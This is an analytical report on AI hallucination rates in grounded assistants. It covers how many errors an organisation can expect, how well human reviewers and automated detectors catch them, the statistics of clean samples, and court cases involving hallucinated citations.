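For later models, OpenAI has mostly published relative improvements. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 26.8% less than its predecessor on high-stakes questions when it used the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI cautions that the underlying error rates don't reflect ordinary use, because it selected prompts on which models are likely to hallucinate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only conversations that users had flagged, and includes the same warning.

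An organisation can't work out how many errors to expect from a relative improvement alone. A 60% cut leaves 400 errors in 10,000 answers if the old error rate was 10%, and 80 if it was 2%. These cards are good evidence that newer models make fewer errors, but they don't replace the rates for everyday use that OpenAI published in 2025.

The size of an improvement also depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged errors, the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of this size. Suppose every answer has ten claims, errors are independent, and the share of wrong claims falls by a third, from 15% to 10%. The share of answers with at least one error then falls from 80%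 to 65%, a reduction of only 19%, because many answers that used to have two or three errors still have one.

### One bad document or 200 separate mistakes

The formula for expected errors works even when errors share a cause, but the formula for at least one error doesn't. Suppose the organisation's 10,000 answers draw on 50 documents, with 200 answers from each. In any month, each document has a 2% chance of being out of date. If it is, all 200 of its answers are wrong, and otherwise none are. The expected number of errors is 50 × 2% × 200, which is again 200, but the months look very different:

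| | Independent errors | Errors from outdated documents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors a month | 200 | 200 |
| Months with no errors | Practically none | 36% |
| Months with exactly 200 | About 3% | 37% |
| Months with 400 or more | Practically none | 26% |

If the errors come from outdated documents, the organisation could have no errors one month and 400 the next without any change to the model. An average over two or three months would be a poor estimate of the long-term error rate.

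The errors also affect some employees more than others. If the outdated document is the heater company's 2023 service guide, employees who arrange collections will repeatedly get the same false promise of free collection, while a colleague who deals only with spare parts may never see it. An employee who doubts the answer and asks the assistant again will probably get the same one, as will anyone else who asks, so matching answers are no evidence that it is right.

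Wrong answers that share a cause are much easier to fix once somebody finds one. In a month with 200 wrong answers, a random sample of 100 answers has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them, whether or not they share a cause. Finding one of many separate mistakes lets the company correct only that one, but if they all come from the old guide, the company can remove the guide after tracing one error to it, search its records for every other answer that cited it, and contact the customers involved.

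A real system will have both kinds of error, so an error log should record which document each wrong answer relied on. Two hundred errors spread across 180 documents would suggest a problem with the model or the search, but if they all came from three documents, somebody could correct those documents in an afternoon.

### Falling rates and growing use

The total number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of answers, so a more accurate system can still produce more errors if people use it more. If the organisation's error rate halves to 1% while its use quadruples to 40,000 answers a month, its expected errors double from 200 to 400. The total falls only if the rate falls by a larger factor than use grows. Growth on that scale is quite plausible, since people tend to use a tool more as it improves.

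A higher total number of errors doesn't necessarily leave the organisation worse off. Without the assistant, employees may have guessed the answers to the extra 30,000 questions or asked colleagues, who also make mistakes. But somebody still has to deal with the 400 errors, and a company that planned its checking for 200 will fall behind, even though its supplier can truthfully say that accuracy has improved.

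Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results, are the best-documented case at very large scale. The New York Times commissioned a test from Oumi, an AI start-up, which ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were correct 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, when they ran on Gemini 3. The error rate fell by two fifths, from 15% to 9%, but the total number of wrong summaries would have stayed the same if the number of summaries had grown by two thirds over that period.

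News reports turned the 9% into widely different totals. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimates about 225 billion false or misleading summaries a year, or roughly 26 million an hour, while TechSpot gives more than 57 million an hour. Both start from Google's five trillion searches a year, but Chandler's total fits an error rate of 9% with summaries on half of all searches, and TechSpot's fits a rate of 10% with a summary on every search. *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, gives only "millions" a day. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cautions that the hourly figures are hard to determine exactly.

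The error rate behind these totals is also uncertain. With 4,326 questions, chance would move a rate of 9% by less than one percentage point either way. The choice of questions matters much more. As The Decoder explains, SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so it should produce more errors than ordinary searches. A Google spokesperson said that the test had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains mistakes and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. Oumi also used its own AI model to judge the answers, and Google can give different summaries for the same search seconds apart.

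The total could still be large even if those objections reduce it a great deal. If only a fifth of searches produced a summary and only 3% of the summaries were wrong, that would be 30 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 82 million a day. Many would be harmless, like the error in the test that gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986. The test didn't measure how often people would have found a wrong answer through ordinary search results, so it can't show whether AI Overviews leave them better or worse informed.

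Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. With Gemini 2, 37% of the correct answers had links that didn't fully support them, and with Gemini 3 the share was 56%. If we count these answers as errors along with the false ones, the error rate rose from 46% to 60%. Readers could confirm fewer answers by following the links, even though more of the answers were true.

### How little a clean sample proves

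If 2% of answers are wrong, a sample of 30 contains no errors 55% of the time, and even a sample of 100 contains none 13% of the time. A manager who reads 30 of the month's answers and finds no errors may therefore be wrong to conclude that the system is safe to rely on.

We can calculate how high the true rate could be after a clean sample. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* randomly chosen answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the one for which

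(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small rates, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Answers checked, with no errors found | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Errors a month that this would allow in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
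| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If the organisation finds no errors in 300 checked answers, it can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 2%, but it could still have almost 100 material errors a month. To support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, it would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors. If the sample of 300 contained one error, the upper limit on its error rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

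Some standard methods understate this uncertainty. Researchers often estimate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the results they already have. If those results contain no errors, neither will any of the new samples, and the estimated range will be 0% to 0%. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI warns that bootstrapped ranges for its capability tests can be too narrow when a success rate is close to 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

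The sample must also be random and, as with conformal filters, later questions must resemble the sampled ones. In one security test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked a target it should have left alone, but OpenAI likewise notes that this zero rate doesn't establish how the model would behave elsewhere.

Clustering weakens the evidence further. In the example with 50 documents, suppose the organisation checks 300 answers, six from each document, and all are right. This shows that none of the documents was out of date that month, so all 10,000 answers were sound. But the six answers from each document were bound to be right or wrong together, so the organisation has only 50 independent observations for predicting later months, not 300. This raises the highest plausible long-term error rate from 1% to 5.8%.

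These limits assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only half of them, 300 answers in which the reviewer finds no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 2%, which is the organisation's current rate.

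## How many of the errors do human reviewers catch?

If a reviewer reads every answer before anyone uses it, the organisation is left with the errors that the reviewer misses. With *n* answers, an error rate of *p* per answer and a catch rate of *c*,

undetected errors = *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*).

A reviewer who caught 70% of the organisation's 200 material errors a month would miss 60. The reviewer would miss 20 at a catch rate of 90%, and 140 at a rate of 30%.

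The formula also assumes that somebody properly corrects each error the reviewer finds. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that either weren't in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

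The catch rate depends mainly on what the reviewer checks. Someone who only confirms that each cited source exists will miss the content errors, which made up most of the failures on HalluHard's research questions when search was on. A reviewer can find those errors only by reading the source or by already knowing enough to doubt the claim.

### Physicians checking AI drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

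The physicians failed to correct most of the errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 participants dealt with errors inadequately. If 13 to 15 is the range across the four errors, 25% to 35% of the physicians caught each one. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

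At that catch rate, the organisation's reviewers would miss between 130 and 150 of its 200 errors. The comparison is loose, because the physicians were checking replies to patients rather than answers with citations, and 20 physicians are a small sample. But more than one in five drafts in the experiment had an error, so the physicians should have had more practice at finding errors than a reviewer who sees one bad answer in 50.

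Other studies report higher rates. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collect several of them alongside the physicians' result, which they also put at about a quarter to a third. Clinicians who had the source document next to the text found 50.4% of omissions in a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026). Twelve radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues (2026) found between 42% and 92% of word-level omissions, with an average of 61.8%. Fox and colleagues consider the 50.4% an optimistic upper limit, and a missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact because the sentence itself looks wrong. (Fox and colleagues are at Composo, a company that runs its own AI judge, so they have some interest in how human reviewers compare.)

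In another result from the same collection, two physicians were right 81% and 69% of the time about whether a clinical text contained an error. These figures count sound texts correctly passed as well as errors caught, so they don't show what share of the errors the physicians found. If half the texts were faulty, a reviewer who passed every sound one and found only 40% of the faulty ones would be 70% accurate. A reviewer who approved all of the organisation's answers without reading them would be 98% accurate.

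Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers may have done so much better than Biro's physicians because errors were very common in those notes and a misheard word often makes a sentence sound odd.

The evidence on omissions is mixed. *For the record* warns that they may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to recognise what isn't there. But Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught few of either. At the heater company, anyone who checked only the five sentences in the answer would probably miss the limescale exclusion, while a colleague who read the warranty terms first might well notice it.

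### What people do with an answer

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on verification, describes a study of 77 people who used a language model to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in the model's output. People who relied on the model too much tended to skip reading the task, copy whole paragraphs and keep going back to the model. Some of them hesitated over false information but then accepted it. Those who relied on it less took care to understand the task and worked through the material in smaller steps.

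Many people don't check AI answers at all, or check only when something seems wrong. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of participants said they never verify a language model's answers, and 25% said whether they do depends on the likely consequences of a mistake. One participant explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." These responses are self-reported, and participants may well overstate how often they check.

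Checking only what looks wrong is a poor way to find errors in grounded answers. The heater company did once offer free collection, so the sentence about it doesn't look wrong. A reviewer using this method would probably question a drug dose of 300 mg but accept one of 45 mg. GPT-4o did the same when Wu and colleagues altered the dose in its source.

### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly with images. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found this prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers on mammograms.

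The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 positive and 50 negative cases to the normal workload of a breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases when half the cases they saw were positive. The service had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during its normal work than these six radiologists did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for a miss rate of up to 30% among radiologists.

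Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who almost always answer "nothing there" get quicker at giving that answer and stop searching too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. Either explanation would fit an employee who has already reviewed dozens of sound answers in a row.

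The effect is also hard to get rid of. *Individual differences* describes seven attempts, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection used short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also raised the number of false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known positives, called catch trials, did no better than having two people screen each case.

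About one in 50 of the answers that the organisation's reviewers check contains a material error, which is close to the range where Wolfe and colleagues found a catch rate of 70%. If the error rate fell to two in 1,000, errors would be rarer than cancers in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women.

None of these experiments involved AI-written text, and checking an answer isn't much like scanning an image. A reviewer who has to open each source and mark the sentence that supports the claim can't finish early in the same way. The effect is probably stronger for a reviewer who reads the answer and waits for something to stand out, because that is much the same job as the baggage screener's.

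### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers can also miss errors that are common. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

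| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists' errors can't be explained by wrong suggestions being rare. The experiment used simulated advice, so it measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they work with an actual product.

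*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without help. The same article reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, which suggests that reviewers may miss content errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study of language model use in which physicians showed automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning even when the model was wrong.

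An experiment with consultants suggests the same. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave them a task chosen to be just beyond what the AI could do well. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, notes that the consultants with AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much. But Lijo points out that people may also check little because they see little at stake, which is plausible in an experiment. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

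One trial in ordinary practice found no such effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes on patients who had first used a chatbot with notes on patients who hadn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. The physicians evidently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the comparison doesn't measure what they did when the chatbot was wrong, so it can't provide a catch rate.

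### Fluent prose and visible citations

Confident, well-written answers probably make people less suspicious, but there is little direct evidence of this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but says none of the studies it identified tested it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics when it had personal information about its opponents. That result doesn't show that reviewers will skip checking a source because the answer reads well, and the personal information may explain much of GPT-4's advantage.

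The best evidence suggests that citations help readers judge which answers to rely on, although they might also reassure readers so much that they don't open the sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with the help of a language model, sometimes with explanations or sources attached to its answers. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on its correct answers and less on its incorrect ones.

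So citations can help people catch errors, at least when the sources contain something useful. The experiment gives less reason to expect this when the cited document is real but irrelevant to the claim, such as the warranty terms cited for the size of the tank. A reader who opens that citation finds nothing that confirms or contradicts the claim, and has to decide whether to keep looking.

### When the system gets better

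Suppose the organisation's error rate falls tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%. If reviewers still caught 70% of errors, the number they missed would also fall tenfold, from 60 to 6. But if errors became so rare that the catch rate dropped to 50%, they would miss 10:

| | Now | Better system, same catch rate | Better system, lower catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors a month | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 50% |
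| Undetected errors | 60 | 6 | 10 |

Undetected errors would then fall to a sixth of the present number instead of a tenth, which is still a large improvement. Even if the reviewers stopped checking, only 20 errors would get through, a third of the present number.

An organisation with excellent reviewers has more to lose if their catch rate falls. If they caught 95% of the 200 errors, they would miss 10 a month. The same tenfold improvement would cut the errors to 20, but if reviewers then caught only 50%, they would still miss 10, so the better system would be no safer. At 40%, they would miss 12.

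These catch rates are invented. Lijo gives a reason to expect some decline, however, even among reviewers who never lose concentration. In his model, each extra minute of checking finds a fixed share of the errors that are still there. With his example values, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair one at this stage, and 600 minutes to deal with one that slips through. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. If *x* is the chance that a draft still contains an error, another minute of checking saves about *x* × 590/5 minutes on average. Checking is worth continuing until that figure falls to one minute, which happens when

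*x* = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%.

A reviewer who knows the error rate will therefore stop at the same point whether the drafts started out good or bad. Applied to 10,000 answers, the model gives these results:

| Error rate | Minutes of checking per answer | Catch rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 85 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 85 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0% | 20 |

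Above an error rate of 0.85%, a more accurate system saves reviewers time but lets through just as many errors. Below that rate, checking is no longer worthwhile, so every error gets through. The finding that the number of missed errors stays exactly the same above 0.85% depends on an assumption about how quickly reviewers find errors, and Lijo shows that under other assumptions it holds only roughly or not at all.

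In the model, a reviewer who believed the error rate was 1% when it was really 2% would spend less than a minute on each answer and miss about 170 of the 200 errors.

Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that could check nine figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when given the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. With the true rate, it tended to check either everything or almost nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change.

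This result came from one AI model following explicit instructions about costs, so it isn't evidence about people. The image experiments involved people, but not text. Together they make some fall in the catch rate plausible, but neither supports a particular number, so the drop from 70% to 50% remains a guess.

### Errors that reached the courts

Court filings provide the largest public record of errors that got past whatever checking took place. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It held about 712 cases in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

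The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall may come from delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 cases date from before 2026, about 230 more than the December count. Charlotin must have added those 230 after that count, and the figures for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

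Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, undercounts the errors because it is limited mainly to decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to find. The database probably also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's mistakes, and a judge has little reason to write a ruling about one of those.

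The count also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. The 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 such filings but only 0.02% of ten million. Charlotin doesn't think the number of cases is especially large, all things considered.

The database is even less useful for estimating catch rates. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Many of the people without lawyers had no professional to check their filings. Some of the lawyers checked and missed the error, while others never checked, and the database doesn't distinguish between them. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) classes 64% of its 100 confirmed or suspected entries as people or companies without lawyers and 18% as lawyers.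 Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors.

Most entries also don't show whether the tool retrieved any documents. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may or may not have searched the web in a given case. The Straits Times says Charlotin's data suggest that specialised tools are more reliable, but drawing that conclusion would require knowing how often lawyers use each kind.

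*United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, is more informative. CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, wrote the lawyer's brief, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of a retrieval-based tool that still hallucinates. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left his staff to supervise the AI's work. These were content errors, which looking up the case names would not have revealed. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, by contrast, the lawyer named two legal research products among her sources, but the court didn't determine which source had produced the errors.

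Similar failures occur outside the courts. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) covers hallucinations in a report on AI from KPMG, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms. It also includes a warning from GPTZero that hallucinated citations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells detection software, so it gains from such warnings, but anyone can check a claim about a published citation by looking for the source. The errors show that a large firm can publish a faulty report under its own name, but they don't show whether the report's writers used a tool with retrieval or whether anyone at KPMG opened the sources before publication.

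## Can automated checks find the errors that people miss?

An automated checker can compare every sentence of all 10,000 answers with the retrieved text, which few organisations could pay people to do. Yu and colleagues ran RT4CHART on 2,675 answers for about one US cent each, so checking the organisation's answers would cost around $104 a month. The software also checks each answer separately, so its catch rate doesn't fall just because errors are rare, as a person's may. But it misses some errors, including some that the writing model or a human reviewer would also miss, and it flags many sound answers.

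### From claims to flags

RT4CHART first uses a language model to split each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own. The model does this without access to the retrieved text, so that text can't influence how the claims are worded. Software then cuts the retrieved text into overlapping windows of 25 sentences, and the model labels each claim as supported by, contradicted by, or absent from each window. The claim's provisional overall label is "contradicted" if any window contradicts it, and "supported" if at least one window supports it and none contradicts it.

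The model then compares each claim with the whole text, because the evidence may be scattered. Yu and colleagues give an example with much shorter windows, where an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. The evidence for this is in three sentences from different windows, so no single window is enough to confirm it. RT4CHART flags the answer if any claim is still contradicted by the text or absent from it after this second comparison.

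If this method made no mistakes on the five-sentence heater answer, it would label the registration rule as contradicted, and the tank size and repair time as absent. It would pass the promise of free collection, because the 2023 guide, which is in the retrieved text, supports it. It would also miss the limescale exclusion, because the answer makes no claim about it.

### Classifiers, judges and internal signals

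Some detectors, such as Vectara's HHEM, are small models trained on labelled examples of faithful and unfaithful answers. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to judge an answer against its source. Tamber and colleagues compared both kinds on four human-labelled sets of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes, so guessing would score 50%.

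When each detector judged whole summaries, the open version of HHEM averaged 65.8%, the best trained classifier (a version of MiniCheck about 60 times larger) 73.5%, and GPT-4o 77.4%. Splitting the summaries into claims before checking them raised HHEM's score slightly but lowered the larger classifier's. Yu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from splitting. When they replaced their whole procedure with a single prompt, the catch rate fell from 71.8% to 63.0%. The score for locating the unsupported words, which would matter more to a reviewer who has to find the faulty sentence, fell from 40.4% to 8.1%.

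RAGLens uses a model's internal activity to detect unsupported claims. Xiong and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth, a public collection of grounded answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. Its balanced accuracy was 76% and 83% with two Llama 2 models, compared with 67% and 73% when they simply asked the same models to judge the answers. Companies usually can't see a commercial model's internal activity, but they can run its answers through an open model and examine that model's activity. Xiong and colleagues also tried this, with some success.

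RAGLens works less well on tasks it wasn't trained for. One version trained on summaries had an AUC of 0.82 on other summaries but only 0.64 on descriptions written from structured data.

Developers can also use a model's internal signals to prevent errors. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a grounded system to avoid answers that its internal activity suggested were false. On the RAGTruth benchmark, the share of its answers with unsupported claims was 3 to 11 percentage points lower than the strongest rival system's.

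### Catch rates on human-labelled answers

Detectors do worst on answers that researchers chose for being hard to judge. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so that people wouldn't spend time labelling obvious errors. The 12 detectors they tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, which is close to guessing. These results don't show how detectors perform on ordinary answers, because the easy cases had been left out. Before the annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, although most of them were specialists in hallucination detection.

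Tamber and colleagues improved on this with a method called FaithJudge. Before the judge assesses a summary, it receives nine other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on their errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13%). It also passed 50 of 84 summaries whose additions were true but absent from the article, like the tank size in the heater answer. The method needs labelled answers based on the same document, so it can't help with a new document. The heater company could still use it to check answers about its warranty terms, which employees presumably ask about every day.

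Mulakkayala and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 other answers from the collection. It caught 740 of 943 faulty answers (78%) and flagged 176 of 1,757 sound ones (10%). This was the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable detector.

The human labels behind these figures are incomplete. Yu and colleagues rechecked RAGTruth by using a language model to pick out doubtful labels and having two people review them. They found errors in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as clean. In one case, the source reported 100 people ill, 95 of them passengers and five crew, but the answer said "100 passengers and 5 crew". Some of the 176 false alarms may therefore have been real errors, and some answers that the detector passed were probably faulty.

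On the corrected labels, RT4CHART caught 92.0% of faulty answers, and 78.1% of the answers it flagged were faulty. Yu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but we can estimate one. They found 1.68 times as many faulty answers as the original labels showed, or roughly 1,580 of the 2,675. RT4CHART would then have flagged about 410 of the 1,090 sound answers, or 37%. By the same estimate, Vectara's detector caught 61% of the faulty answers and flagged about 10% of the sound ones. Replacing RT4CHART's inexpensive model with the stronger GLM-4.7 raised the catch rate to 99.2% but also raised the estimated false-alarm rate to 73%.

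The catch rate also depends on how thoroughly people labelled the answers. For 408 answers from the same RAGTruth test set, other annotators marked ten times as many unsupported passages as the original annotators had. Measured against the newer labels, RT4CHART caught 71.8% of the faulty answers and Vectara's detector caught 26.9%.

### When 98% of answers are sound

Suppose the organisation buys a detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, much like the one Mulakkayala and colleagues trained. It flags 160 of the month's 200 materially wrong answers and misses 40. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 sound answers, so only 14% of the 1,140 flagged answers are wrong.

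On RAGTruth, 81% of the answers that Mulakkayala and colleagues' detector flagged were faulty. The difference arises because more than a third of all RAGTruth answers were faulty, compared with one in 50 at the organisation. A supplier who advertises that four in five flags are correct may be reporting an accurate test result that is a poor guide to the share of flags that will be correct for a customer.

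If people review only the flagged answers and catch 70% of the errors in them, they find 112 and miss 48. The detector missed another 40, so 88 errors remain. Reviewing every answer at the same catch rate would leave 60 errors, 28 fewer, but people would have to read 10,000 answers instead of 1,140.

The reviewers' catch rate might not stay at 70%. One in seven flagged answers is wrong, compared with one in 50 overall, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If the catch rate rose to 85%, 64 errors would remain, and at 87.5% the result would match that of a full review. But six in seven flags are false alarms, and reviewers who get used to dismissing them could do worse. At a catch rate of 50%, 120 errors would remain. Even if reviewers caught every error in the flagged answers, the 40 errors in answers that weren't flagged would remain.

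The published rates give quite different results when applied to the organisation's 10,000 answers:

| Detector | Answers flagged | Errors among them | Errors missed by the detector | Errors left if reviewers catch 70% of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,140 | 160 | 40 | 88 |
| Vectara's detector (estimated false alarms) | about 1,150 | 122 | 78 | 115 |
| FaithJudge | about 1,470 | 163 | 37 | 86 |
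| RT4CHART (estimated false alarms) | about 3,860 | 184 | 16 | 71 |

RT4CHART leaves the fewest errors but requires more than three times as much reading as the detector in the example. The table shouldn't be used to choose a product, because the detectors were tested on different answers and none of the tests counted *material* errors. The organisation would have to measure both rates on its own answers.

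### What automatic repair removes

An organisation could have software correct the flagged answers instead of reviewers. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested this on the 916 RAGTruth answers that their detector had flagged. Software split the answers into 7,926 claims, and a language model estimated how likely the source was to support each one. The software then tried to correct the 3,014 claims that scored below 50%.

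The researchers compared three repairs. The simplest deleted every low-scoring claim. Another replaced the claim with a matching passage from the source, or deleted it if there was no acceptable passage. The most elaborate had a model rewrite the claim, and fell back on replacement or deletion if the rewrite failed a check. Three language models then judged the results. In one case, the judge was the same model that had scored the claims. Some figures in the table are calculated from the reported differences.

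| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged faulty: Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Deletion removed the most errors but also the most text, leaving 64.3% of the original wording compared with 80.1% for rewriting. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their percentages are unreliable because the Qwen judge passed only about a quarter of the answers that people had marked as clean, and the Gemma judge passed 2%.

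Much of the deleted content was sound. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the human labels. Of these, the model sent 1,035 of the 1,206 faulty claims (86%) to repair, along with 1,549 sound ones. Deletion therefore removed about three sound claims for every two faulty ones, although the incomplete labels probably make the ratio look somewhat worse than it was.

Replacing text can also damage an answer, even when nothing is deleted. In one case, software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence from the source about its confusing menu. This still counted as kept content under the measure of retained text.

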